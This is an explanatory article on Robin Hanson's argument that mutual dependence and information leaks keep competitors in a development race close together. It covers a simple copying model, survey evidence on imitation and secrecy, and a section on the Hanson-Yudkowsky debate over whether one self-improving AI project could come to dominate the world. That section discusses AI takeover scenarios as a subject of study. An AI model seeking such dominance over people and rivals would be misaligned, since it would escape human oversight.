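# How mutual dependence and information leaks narrow the gap between competitors in a development race

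## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

In a development race, several organisations work on the same kind of product at the same time, and they rarely do equally well. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson considered several firms competing to make the next lawn mower or cell phone. He asked how much better the best firm would do, in quality for cost, than the average firm, the second best or the worst. He listed several factors that affect the answer, including two that he argued keep the winner closer to the rest. Competitors who need inputs from one another share in each other's success, and competitors who can find out what their rivals are doing copy whatever works best.

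*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints Hanson's post, "Friendliness Factors". He asked the question because the more competitors' results differ in one round, the more each competitor should worry that the round will be its last.

### Measuring the gap

Hanson uses "variance" to mean the spread of competitors' results, measured by how far the best is from the average, the second best or the worst. He does not mean the statistical measure, which is the average squared deviation from the mean.

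The leader's gap over the runner-up and its gap over the average can move in opposite directions. Suppose each firm's quality is a random draw between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. With three firms, the best will score 75 on average and the runner-up 50, so the best leads both the runner-up and the expected average of 50 by 25 points. With nine firms, the best will score 90 on average and the runner-up 80, so the lead over the runner-up shrinks to 10 points while the lead over the average grows to 40. Hanson expects this pattern in general when more competitors join, but where rare and enormous successes are possible, the gap between first and second can stay the same or widen.

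A lead is the leader's advantage at a given moment, and a lag is the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. The lead equals the lag multiplied by the leader's pace of progress. If the leader improves by 2 points a month, a follower eight months behind trails by 16 points. If the lag then halves to four months while the pace rises to 10 points a month, the follower trails by 40 points, even though it is fewer months behind.

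### The two factors

Hanson's one-sentence entry on interdependence claims that when firms need inputs from each other, "winner gains are also supplier gains", and that this reduces variance. For example, suppose two firms make mowers, and one of them also builds the engines for both. If the other firm's mower dominates the market, the engine builder loses mower sales but sells more engines, which gives it money for the next round.

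The phrase "inputs from each other" can be read in two ways. Read strictly, it describes rivals who supply one another, as the engine builder does, so part of the winner's gain goes to the loser. Read more loosely, it covers rivals who depend on the same outsiders, such as two mower makers who buy from an independent engine company or sell through the same chain of shops. In that case, part of the winner's gain goes to a third party instead, which reduces the winner's profit but not its mower's lead over the rival's.

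Hanson's wording in the list supports the strict reading, but some of his other writing is closer to the loose one. Later that November he posted extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint. In it he criticises futurists for imagining self-sufficient space colonies, factories and AI projects even though innovation in each part of the world depends on advances everywhere else. This is dependence on a whole economy, most of which is not in the race. It may well make it hard for one project to outrun the world, but we can infer little from it about whether that project can outrun its nearest rival.

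In the entry on "info leaks", Hanson writes that the more competitors can learn about each other's efforts, "the more the best will be copied", and the less their results vary. An information leak here is any way a competitor learns about a rival's efforts or methods, whether or not the rival intends it. This includes cases with no breach of secrecy, such as when a firm buys a rival's mower and takes it apart, or reads a rival's patent. Hanson assumes that the follower can tell which approach is best and can reproduce it.

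### The rest of the list

Of the fifteen entries, some concern the competitors' starting positions or their market, such as how much effort they spend and whether buyers want to use the same product as everyone else. Five others directly concern leaks or interdependence.

Leaks are more useful when competitors share standards, because common design features, processes or ways of recording information help them understand and use what they learn about each other. For example, a competitor can easily copy a rival's blade if both use the same shaft. Legal barriers can reduce both mutual dependence and leaks, because they may stop competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs.

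Sharing deals could widen or narrow the gap between competitors. Firms that own large stakes in each other, form a co-operative or hold the same values mind less when another of them wins. Hanson concludes that such firms will tolerate a wider gap, but will also share more information, which narrows it. He does not guess which effect is larger.

Compounding advantage, which Hanson calls cumulative advantage, is the tendency of one win to make the next more likely. The winner of each round enters the next with more money, so competitors' resources and results diverge. In each round, copying then has to close more than the gap created by the last win. A race with many information leaks can therefore still produce a runaway winner if the rewards of winning are large and quick enough.

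The last of the five is lumpy design. The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, the more quality will vary between firms. Hanson doubts that progress is usually like this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field. He reads the literature on innovation as describing many small advances and occasionally a few bigger ones.

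Lumpiness also affects how much a leak helps rivals, an interaction that Hanson's list leaves out. If a mower's quality depends on one clever blade shape, the first firm to find it jumps ahead, but a single look at the blade may be enough for everyone else to follow. If quality depends on a thousand workshop habits, no firm jumps ahead suddenly, but rivals also can't catch up just by looking. So many small improvements, which Hanson expects to keep competitors close together, may also make copying slow.

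### The argument about AI

Hanson used the mower example in a larger debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, *Overcoming Bias*. In late 2008 they were debating whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would come to dominate the world. They called such a burst "foom". Two days after posting his list, Hanson estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He believed Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10 per cent.

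Hanson had begun with an imaginary company, UberTool. The company develops tools that help improve one another, keeps its main improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. It is in effect a competitor that leaks little and has little need of others. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. One team's failure is weak evidence about teams in general, but it illustrates what Hanson thought a closed project would lack.

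Hanson published the historical part of his case five months before the list, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He took what psychologists call the outside view, setting aside detailed scenarios of how AI might develop and looking for a class of similar past events. He counted four times when a much faster mode of growth appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Early adopters of each mode gained at the expense of others, but their gains seemed to him to shrink each time. He offered three reasons for this.

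One concerns how many generations a head start lasts. Suppose a first mover's head start lasts a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double, say a tenth. If doubling takes 1,000 years, the first mover's descendants have a century, or about four generations, to displace their neighbours. If it takes 15 years, the head start lasts only eighteen months, far less than one generation.

Another reason is information sharing. When lineages cannot learn from each other, a new insight can spread only if those who have it displace those who don't. Better ways of sharing information let insights spread without displacement. The remaining reason is interdependence. Competitors who rely on one another find it harder to displace each other, and Hanson used this to explain why Britain, where industry began, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe.

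From this he concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality. He conceded that the argument from generations is sensitive to changes in generation length, and software that can copy itself in minutes would be a very large change. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on sharing and interdependence, which he called relatively robust trends. By November he was relying on one of them. In "Friendliness Factors" he attributed the smaller differences in success under farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because of shared standards.

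Four events are weak evidence for a trend, and because the three explanations all predict the same decline, we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. It is also open to dispute whether AI belongs in the class. Yudkowsky objected that to use one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". A reader commenting on *Outside View of Singularity* made a narrower and perhaps more troublesome objection. Farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret because others can work them out by observation, whereas an AI developer can keep its code on its own server.

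### What Yudkowsky accepted and what he added

Yudkowsky first objected to the list's title. By a "friendly" AI he meant one with good goals, which a single dominant AI might have. After Hanson reworded the post, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and proposed more. Hanson then added many of these suggestions, so the surviving version is partly joint work. Its entries on antitrust and sharing deals closely resemble two of Yudkowsky's suggestions.

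Two of Yudkowsky's additions show where he and Hanson disagreed. Recursivity is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood it, and saw no reason for AIs to have more compounding advantage than human teams with tools. Structure variance is how much competitors differ in design. The more they differ, the more their results vary and the less shared standards help.

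They returned to this second point in December. Yudkowsky argued that AI systems with different architectures would struggle to trade what they had learned, since each would in effect store its thoughts in its own language. Hanson answered that new technologies typically start out in many styles and then converge, and that commercial developers try much harder than researchers to match standards. The two men therefore had very different expectations of how much a leak would help a competitor in AI.

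Yudkowsky also described when sharing would matter. If progress in a technology is smooth enough, no participant takes everything, even when nobody shares. If progress is somewhat steep, a participant who does not share can pull ahead through compound growth, while sharing would limit the leader to a small part of the total. If there are cliffs, one further discovery can let its finder take over, whatever the participants shared before. He thought that nanotechnology, which means building machines at the scale of molecules, was probably steep, and that AI had cliffs. Hanson had not yet seen an argument that AI would differ so much from other technologies. Under Yudkowsky's account, leaks decide the outcome only in the somewhat steep case, so one can accept Hanson's whole argument about lawn mowers and still expect a single AI to win.

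Both men's arguments show that the claim covers only the gap between competitors. Competitors can stay close to one another and still be far ahead of everybody else. As Yudkowsky put it near the end of the debate, it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans.

Hanson wrote that people who fear one competitor will dominate the next big innovation should favour whatever reduces the spread, but that anyone who cares mainly about how good the winner is should want more spread, because the best firm then tends to be better. If nine firms draw their quality scores at random from between 40 and 60, the best will score 58 on average. If they draw from between 0 and 100, the best will average 90, although the average firm scores 50 in both cases. This comparison holds the average fixed, but copying can raise it, because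 a firm that adopts its rival's better blade makes a better mower than it did before.

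## How do copying and shared gains change the gap between rivals?

Hanson gave the direction of each factor's effect on the gap between rivals, but not its size. The small model below, made for this reference, illustrates how much copying it takes to keep rivals close when luck and past success continually widen the gap. Its numbers don't represent any real industry.

### Copying against luck

A firm's log quality is the natural logarithm of its product's quality. On this scale equal ratios are equal distances, so a mower that is 10 per cent better than its rival is ahead by about 0.095, whether both are good or both are bad. While the pace of progress holds steady, a lead of a given size also equals a fixed number of months of progress.

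In each round, every firm's log quality first changes by a random shock. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance S (in the statistical sense, not Hanson's). Every firm then closes a share c of its gap to the best firm. If c is 0.1, a firm that was 0.50 behind after the shocks ends the round 0.45 behind.

Without copying, nothing narrows the gaps that luck creates between firms. The variance across firms grows each round by S, the variance of one round's shocks. After 100 rounds it is 100S, so a firm's typical distance from the average (the standard deviation) is ten times the size of a typical shock.

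Copying multiplies every gap by (1 − c), and therefore multiplies the variance by (1 − c)². If the variance is V at the end of one round, it will be (1 − c)²(V + S) at the end of the next. It stops changing when copying removes as much as the shocks add, which happens at

V = S(1 − c)² / (1 − (1 − c)²).

Without copying, the gap between firms grows forever, but even a little copying makes it level off. The long-run variance of log quality is 0.81S/0.19, or about 4.3S, when c = 0.1, and 0.25S/0.75, or about 0.33S, when c = 0.5. If a typical shock changes quality by about 10 per cent, S is 0.01. A firm one standard deviation above the average then has a product about 23 per cent better than average with the weaker copying, and about 6 per cent better with the stronger copying.

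### When winning pays for the next win

Compounding advantage widens the gap. Firms that did well have more to invest, so suppose every difference between firms grows by a factor of (1 + a) at the start of each round. If a is 0.2, a lead of 0.50 becomes 0.60 before any luck or copying. The size of a depends on how much of a win the winner can turn into resources. A reader commenting on Hanson's list at Overcoming Bias said that this varies greatly within the economy, and thought it was very low for internet businesses.

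Each round, copying closes a fraction c of the gap and compounding widens what remains by a fraction a, so the gap is multiplied by (1 − c)(1 + a). The spread stays finite only if this product is below 1. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the product is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. An existing lead then grows by 8 per cent a round and doubles in about nine rounds, even though every rival copies a tenth of the leader's advantage each round.

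Now suppose the firms depend on each other. Each spends half of this extra investment money on inputs from the rest of the field, and the firms share the resulting income equally. Each firm keeps half of its own feedback and gets the same supplier income as everyone else, so a falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The product of the two factors is now 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and the variance eventually settles at a finite but large value, about 41S. With 10 per cent shocks, a firm one standard deviation above the average has a product 89 per cent better than average.

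| Share of gap copied (c) | Compounding (a) | Product (1 − c)(1 + a) | Variance after 10 rounds | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 10S | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.7S | 4.3S |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 85S | no limit |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 27S | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 18S | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 7.4S | 41S |

In this example, neither force alone brings the product below 1. Halving the feedback without any copying leaves it at 1.10, and copying a tenth of the gap without halving the feedback leaves it at 1.08. Copying can keep the gap bounded by itself if c is greater than a/(1 + a), which is one sixth when a is 0.2. Sharing the gains cannot do this alone, because even if firms pooled all of the feedback, so that a fell to zero, luck would still add S to the variance every round. Sharing does reduce the amount of copying needed, and halving the feedback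 here lowers it from one sixth of the gap to one eleventh.

The threshold matters less in a short race. When the product is 0.99, the variance of the gap takes about 34 rounds to reach half its limit. After ten rounds, the standard deviation is 2.7 times a typical shock, compared with 4.2 times when the product is 1.08. An observer of one such race would struggle to tell which side of the threshold it was on.

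The model is also relevant to the two readings of Hanson's phrase "inputs from each other". If the firms bought their inputs from an outside engine company, a would still fall to 0.1, since the winner would have less to reinvest, and its lead would grow more slowly. But the money would leave the race instead of going to rivals, so all the firms would have less to spend on improvement.

A better input that every firm can buy does not narrow the gap if it improves all their products by the same proportion. Suppose a new engine makes every mower 25 per cent better. A mower of quality 100 rises to 125 and one of quality 80 rises to 100. The better mower is still 25 per cent ahead, and its lead in points has grown from 20 to 25. In the model, the engine adds the same amount to every log quality, so the spread stays the same. Selling the engine would narrow the gap only if the weaker firms made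 better use of it than the stronger ones, or received the money paid for it.

### The number of rivals

In this model the leader's margin depends on the number of firms, though the long-run variance does not. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so do the firms' positions around the field's average. The best of n firms is then expected to be n times the integral of xΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x) standard deviations above the average, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the formula for any rank.

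With three firms, the best is expected to be 0.85 standard deviations above the average and the second exactly average, so the leader is 0.85 ahead of both the runner-up and the average. With ten firms, the best is at 1.54 and the second at 1.00, according to a table from the University of Washington. The lead over the runner-up falls to 0.54 while the lead over the average rises to 1.54, the same pattern as in the earlier example with equally likely scores.

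With c = 0.1, no compounding and 10 per cent shocks, the leader's product is about 19 per cent better than the runner-up's when three firms compete. When ten compete, it is about 12 per cent better than the runner-up's and 37 per cent better than the average. So we can infer little about how effective copying is from the gap between first and second unless we also know how many firms are competing.

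Copying also raises the average firm's quality. The model's shocks average zero, so without copying the average firm would not improve. With copying, one firm's good luck spreads to the others, and firms can partly undo bad luck by copying someone else. In the long run, ten firms that each close a tenth of the gap improve by about 3.6 per cent a round, and if they close half of it they improve by about 9 per cent. *Eventually, Noise and Imitation Implies Balanced Growth* (Luttmer, 2012) derives the same effect in a full economic model, where the long-run growth rate exceeds the average rate at which individual firms innovate. In *Imitation, proximity, and growth* (2013), stronger imitation of the leaders also raises growth, and it reduces inequality between firms. The small model's figures assume that firms innovate just as much when rivals are copying them, which may be false.

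### What published models add

Economists usually study these forces through productivity, or how much a firm produces from given inputs. The published model most similar to the small model comes from König, Lorenz and Zilibotti (2016), in *Innovation vs. imitation and the evolution of productivity distributions*. They place firms on a ladder whose rungs are equal steps in log productivity. On its turn, a firm either does its own research or imitates. Research takes it up one rung with probability p. To imitate, it meets another firm at random and, if that firm is higher up, tries to climb towards it. It climbs each rung with probability q and stops at the first failure. They call q absorptive capacity, meaning a firm's ability to use what it learns from others.

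Two extreme cases match the small model. If firms only do research, the distribution of log productivity approaches a bell curve whose variance, p(1 − p) times the elapsed time, grows without limit. If firms only imitate, they all end up as productive as the best firm was at the start, and progress stops.

When a field mixes research and imitation, the gap between firms depends on who copies. If some firms always do research and others always imitate, the variance still grows forever, because unlucky researchers never learn from lucky ones. If firms can switch, those far behind choose to imitate and those near the front choose research. The distribution of firms can then settle into a travelling wave, which moves up the ladder at a steady speed without changing shape. A wave also forms when every firm chooses between research and imitation at random, although it moves more slowly. So a high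 average rate of copying is not enough to keep competitors close together if some never copy, perhaps from pride or lack of access.

König and colleagues also find a threshold, but with a different cause. In the small model, a firm that is twice as far behind gains twice as much from a round of copying. On their ladder, a firm that imitates a much better one climbs only q/(1 − q) rungs on average, however far ahead the other is. With p and q both at 0.1, the firm gains 0.11 rungs from imitation, hardly more than the 0.10 it can expect from its own research, and in their simulations the variance keeps growing. With q at 0.5, a laggard can gain a full rung on average, and the wave is stable. Further simulations suggested that for lower values of p, a stable wave appears whenever q is at least five times p. Imperfect copying can therefore let the gaps between firms keep growing even if winning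 brings no compounding advantage.

Among 17,404 French firms observed from 1995 to 2003, the distribution of productivity moved upwards at a steady rate and kept roughly the same shape, like a travelling wave. The model fit these data best with p at 0.0049 and q at 0.106, a ratio of about 22, which is well inside the stable region. With perfect copying, the model could match the spread of productivity only by predicting too much growth.

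This is good evidence that copying can keep the gaps between firms in an economy from growing, but weaker evidence about a race. Each firm in the model is the technological leader in its own industry and learns from leaders in other industries, so the firms don't compete for the same customers. The French sample follows the same firms throughout, so it leaves out any that fell behind and closed. Nine years of data can show that the spread between firms was stable, but many mechanisms other than copying could have kept it stable.

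The effect of the number of rivals on the gap also depends on the shape of the wave. The wave's upper end is a Pareto distribution, which has many more very productive firms than a bell curve and falls off exponentially on a log scale. If competitors' results are independent draws from an exponential tail, the expected log gap between first and second is the same for three firms as for ten or a hundred. The fall from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations depends on assuming a bell curve.

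Most of these models contain so many firms that individual luck averages out. *Innovation and imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) also studies a fixed, finite number of firms. In each round, a firm may advance one step and a newcomer may copy it exactly, after which the lowest firms drop out to keep the number constant. The gap between the best and worst firms settles around a value proportional to the logarithm of the number of firms, so going from 100 firms to 10,000 only doubles it. The gap stays small partly because the lowest firms are removed, whereas in the small model every firm stays in the race.

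The gap between the best and worst firms also fluctuates. Occasionally one firm has a long run of successes and breaks away, until its imitators, and their imitators, replace a large part of the industry. If the usual gap is L, breakaways come at intervals proportional to L³, and the industry takes a time proportional to L² to absorb each one. If the usual gap is twice as large, breakaways are eight times rarer but last four times as long. One firm can therefore be far ahead for a while even if the long-run gap is stable, and if it could do something irreversible in that time, its rivals' eventual catching up would not help. These results hold for very large numbers of firms, and Benhabib and colleagues doubt that even 10,000 is clearly enough. The results are a poor guide to the size or timing of breakaways among five or ten competitors.

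The small model also treats copying as free and automatic. In *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (Perla and Tonetti, 2014), a firm must choose between producing with its current technology and paying to search for a better one to imitate. The least productive firms risk the search, and their imitation drives growth. *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2021) lets firms innovate as well. Innovation widens the spread of technologies across firms and adoption narrows it, but because adoption costs money, a gap always remains between the best and worst technologies in use.

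In one version of the model in *Innovation and imitation*, a firm can pay a fixed cost to jump to the front. A firm just behind the leader would gain too little to justify the cost, so it waits until it has fallen far enough behind. Firms therefore remain spread out between the front and the point where jumping becomes worthwhile. Cheaper copying moves that point closer to the front, but the passage of time does not. Some followers may never want to close the gap. In *Catch-up and fall-back through innovation and imitation*, Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2014) consider agents who find imitation more productive the further behind they are. These agents can do best by staying at a fixed ratio below the frontier and copying the innovators.

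Firms might also choose to stay close to their rivals. Another reader of Hanson's list pointed to carmakers, who measure each new car against competitors' cars and deliberately design it to be similar. Other firms avoid the contest by looking for a niche, and the single scale of quality that all these models use is the wrong measure for them.

The larger omission is compounding advantage. König and colleagues leave out the cost of research, and in their model a firm's chance of success does not depend on its past earnings. *Innovation and imitation* leaves out any effect of a firm's size on its growth. A firm in either model cannot use the earnings from one success to fund the next, so neither model accounts for the income a firm gets from supplying its rivals. Both support the claim that copying can limit a lead gained by luck. Whether it can also limit the lead of a firm that reinvests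 its earnings depends on the actual sizes of a and c, which these models were not built to measure.

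## How fast do secrets reach rivals, and what speeds or slows them?

In the small model, firms copy the leader at the end of every round. In practice, a rival must first find out what the leader has done and then build its own version. Economists have measured these delays mainly by surveying research managers. Their answers suggest that news of a rival's work usually arrives within a year or two, and that copying it often takes longer.

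### How long copying takes

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and reported in 1985 that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year after the firm finished developing it.

*Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) analyses the replies of 423 firms that did research to a similar survey in Flanders in 2014. Of these, 65 per cent said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors. Only 82 firms estimated how long this took. Their average was about 15 months, and 30 per cent said 18 months or more. Firms in trial interviews had found the question hard to answer. Both surveys also miss any leaks that firms did not notice.

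Imitating a new product is often slow and expensive. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, which he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent as long, from the start of applied research to the product's launch. Costs varied widely, and for about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much as innovation. Nobody had yet imitated 14 of the products, so the figures for those are the innovators' estimates.

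Because imitation takes so long, how far a rival lags depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose an innovator needs 60 months to bring a product to market and an imitator needs 42, which is 70 per cent as long. A rival that starts when the product goes on sale will be 42 months behind. But if the innovator decides on full development in month 24 and the news leaks 15 months later, in month 39, a rival that starts at once will launch in month 81, only 21 months behind. The lag may be longer, since the rival has no finished product to examine.

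*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the largest survey of leaks, conducted at Yale. In it, 650 research executives in 130 lines of business estimated how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. For a typical unpatented product, the median answer was a year or less in 85 of 129 industries. For a major unpatented product, it was one to three years in 89 of them. In most industries, duplicating the major product would also cost more than half of what the innovator spent on research.

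The executives generally expected major innovations to take longer to copy than typical ones. A firm that makes a large advance therefore tends to start with a bigger lead and keep it longer.

Even a firm that knows all about a better method may be slow to use it. Mansfield found that in the American coal, steel, railway and brewing industries, more than ten years generally passed between the first commercial use of an important new technique and the point when all the major firms had begun using it.

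### How information gets out

Levin and colleagues also asked the executives to rate how well different ways of learning about a rival's technology worked, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Doing one's own research | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
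| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A firm's own research ranks first among the ways to learn from others. A firm that knows roughly what a competitor has achieved can often work out how it was done, and learn things useful to its other projects along the way. The ratings are opinions, and executives in the same industry often disagreed, so small differences between ratings mean little.

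Reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works, reveals more about products than about processes because the process stays in the factory when the product is sold. How much it reveals depends on the product's complexity. Executives in guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery thought patents gave weak protection, yet expected duplication to be very expensive. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because these products are hard to reverse-engineer.

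Staff who change employers can take unwritten knowledge with them. For about one in seven of the products in Mansfield's study, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. In many of these cases the innovator had a technological edge over its rivals, often based on long experience that was not described in its patents. A rival can acquire some of this experience by hiring the people who have it. Average ratings for hiring differ sharply between industries. In one group of 43 industries, hiring a rival's researchers was the best way to learn about its new processes, with an average score of 5.1, but in another group of 19 it scored only 2.4.

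Outsiders who work for several firms can have a similar effect. Firms in Flanders were about 2.4 percentage points more likely to report a leak for each additional outside research consultant working on their premises, after Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen controlled for firm size, age, industry and research spending. Suppliers can also carry know-how between their customers.

Know-how also reaches rivals when engineers talk to each other. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the know-how an engineer needs is too specialised to appear in any publication. The people most likely to have it are engineers at competing firms that make similar products. Asking one of them can be much quicker than solving the problem again, and the favour can be returned later. Von Hippel studied this kind of trade among American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. The trade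 leaks know-how selectively, because an engineer who has nothing to offer may get little help.

Anyone can read a publication, but putting its ideas to use takes time. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how quickly one firm's work feeds into another's, and reports that the most common lag between firms is 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than those in the surveys, partly because they include the time the second firm takes to use the idea and publish the result.

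Sometimes a rival learns only that something works. Suppose there are ten ways to attempt a design and at most one will succeed. If one does, a firm that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average to find it. A rival that learns which one succeeded needs a single attempt. A rival that learns only that one of them succeeded still needs 5.5 on average, but it no longer risks trying all ten for nothing, and it can justify the expense to its investors. The leaked development decisions that Mansfield asked about are weaker evidence than news of a success, because they show only that a competitor thinks the attempt is worthwhile.

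### The Cornish steam engines

Mines in Cornwall deliberately shared information about their steam engines, leaving a rare record of how the best and average engines performed over many years. The mines used the engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive there. Until 1800 James Watt's patent covered the best engines, and his firm charged mine owners a share of their fuel savings. In 1811, after the patent had expired, a group of mine managers began publishing monthly reports on their engines' performance, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* after the first editor, Joel Lean. The reports listed each engine's "duty", the weight of water it could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal, along with details of its design and the engineer's name.

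Alessandro Nuvolari, in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2004), treats this as a case of collective invention, in which competitors improve a technology by sharing their results. Several conditions favoured sharing. No single mine could much influence the price of its ore, so one mine lost little when another's pumping costs fell. Many investors held shares in several mines and gained from improvement in any of them. The engineers worked for more than one mine, and a good entry in the *Reporter* advertised their skill.

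The average duty rose from about 20 million pounds in 1813 to about 48 million by the mid-1830s, while the duty of the best engine rose from about 26 million to over 90 million. The gap widened, with the best engine going from roughly a third better than the average to almost twice as good, even though the information was available to anyone who read the *Reporter*.

Engineers could still have been learning from each other despite the gap between the best engines and the average. An average engine in the mid-1830s performed about as well as the best had ten years earlier, so the field as a whole was following the leaders. A mine could not rebuild a large engine each time a better design appeared, so old engines stayed in the average for years. The number of engines in the *Reporter* also roughly doubled, which tends to put the best further above the average. The gap might have been narrower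 if the figures had compared only each engineer's newest engine.

We also can't tell how large the gap would have been without the *Reporter*. But the case is evidence against the expectation that open information narrows the gap between the best and the average. Followers can learn a great deal and still fall further behind when the leaders are improving quickly, as some Cornish engineers were in the late 1820s.

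### Patents and secrecy

A patent slows copying by forbidding others to use the invention, but it also helps copiers by requiring the inventor to publish a description of it. The evidence suggests that the ban usually matters more than the disclosure, and that neither matters much outside a few industries.

In Mansfield's study, patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent, with increases of about 30 per cent for prescription drugs and about 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. Rivals still imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. Firms thought patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 per cent.

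Levin and colleagues found the same divide between industries. Executives said the main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally "invent around" them. Inventing around a patent is harder in chemicals, where a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, than in machinery, where it must judge whether two components do the same work in much the same way. For each type of innovation, between two and fourteen industries reported that patents made duplication cheaper or quicker, perhaps because the patent documents revealed useful information.

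The Flemish survey distinguishes leaks from imitation. Firms with more patents for their size were less likely to report imitation, but about equally likely to report leaks. The predicted chance of imitation was a little over 10 percentage points lower for a firm with the average level of patenting among firms that had patents than for a firm with none. It was about 17 points higher for a firm that had a leak. These figures come from a single survey, and firms that patent may differ from others in ways the survey did not record.

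Patents can also determine which firms take part in an exchange. In semiconductors, new chips build on so many earlier inventions that firms license their patents to each other. Levin and colleagues write that established firms rarely license a newcomer until it has a significant share of the market. This keeps the established firms close to each other while making it harder for others to join them.

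The Yale executives rated secrecy above patents for new processes, by 4.3 to 3.5, but below patents for new products, by 3.6 to 4.3. They rated being first higher than either, at 5.1 for processes and 5.4 for products. Secrecy seemed to have become more important by 1994, when Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories. They found that firms in most industries relied chiefly on secrecy and lead time, and least on patents. Secrecy about products had become much more common since the Yale survey, though the comparison is rough because the later survey used a different measure, the share of innovations that each method had protected effectively.

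### Employment law

Non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave, can block one of the main ways secrets leak. California has refused to enforce most of them since the nineteenth century, while Massachusetts long enforced them. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this difference helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer firms around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs took their know-how with them. Both states protected trade secrets, but an employer relying on trade-secret law must show that a former employee used or disclosed something specific, whereas one enforcing a non-compete clause need only show where that person now works.

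Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). Using monthly survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry, they found that those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 per cent more often than average. Mobility was also high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests a statewide cause. But they found no similar effect in other Californian industries, so California law cannot be the whole explanation.

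Michigan provides a cleaner test because it began allowing non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older statute. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then became less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in comparable states. The effect was strongest for narrowly specialised inventors, whose knowledge is probably the most useful to a direct competitor. Both studies measure how often people moved, not how much their new employers learned from them.

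### Standards, exchange and shared owners

Hanson expected shared standards to make leaks more useful, and the computer industry partly supports this. *Understanding the Silicon Valley Phenomena* (Aoki and Takizawa, 2002) describes firms that each made one module of a computer, such as a disk drive, to fit a common interface. Rivals shared the information needed to make the parts fit together but hid their work on each part's internals.

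A modular design therefore spreads some kinds of knowledge and makes it easier to withhold others. It also lets a firm with an excellent disk drive sell it without making the rest of the computer, so small entrants can challenge a large firm one part at a time. For the same reason, the drive maker's lead does not extend to processors or screens. This account rests on a description of the industry and a theoretical model, and includes no measure of how quickly rivals learned from each other.

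Competitors must talk to each other to set a standard, which can bring them into conflict with antitrust law. *Overcoming Impediments to Information Sharing* (Aviram and Tor, 2004) reviews how American authorities treated such exchanges. The authorities mainly worried that firms might use them to fix prices. Airlines, for example, had allegedly used a shared reservation system to signal to each other which fares they thought too low. The authorities therefore forbade firms to seek confidential information about competitors' prices or plans when approving some mergers and ventures. Exchanges about technology carry less of this risk, but a cautious firm may avoid those as well.

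Relaxing the law might not increase sharing much. Aviram and Tor argue that firms often share less than would be good for society, and sometimes less than would be good for themselves. A firm that helps a rival loses part of its own advantage, which they call degradation. Managers used to treating another company as an enemy may also overlook exchanges that would benefit both companies, or prefer to leave things as they are.

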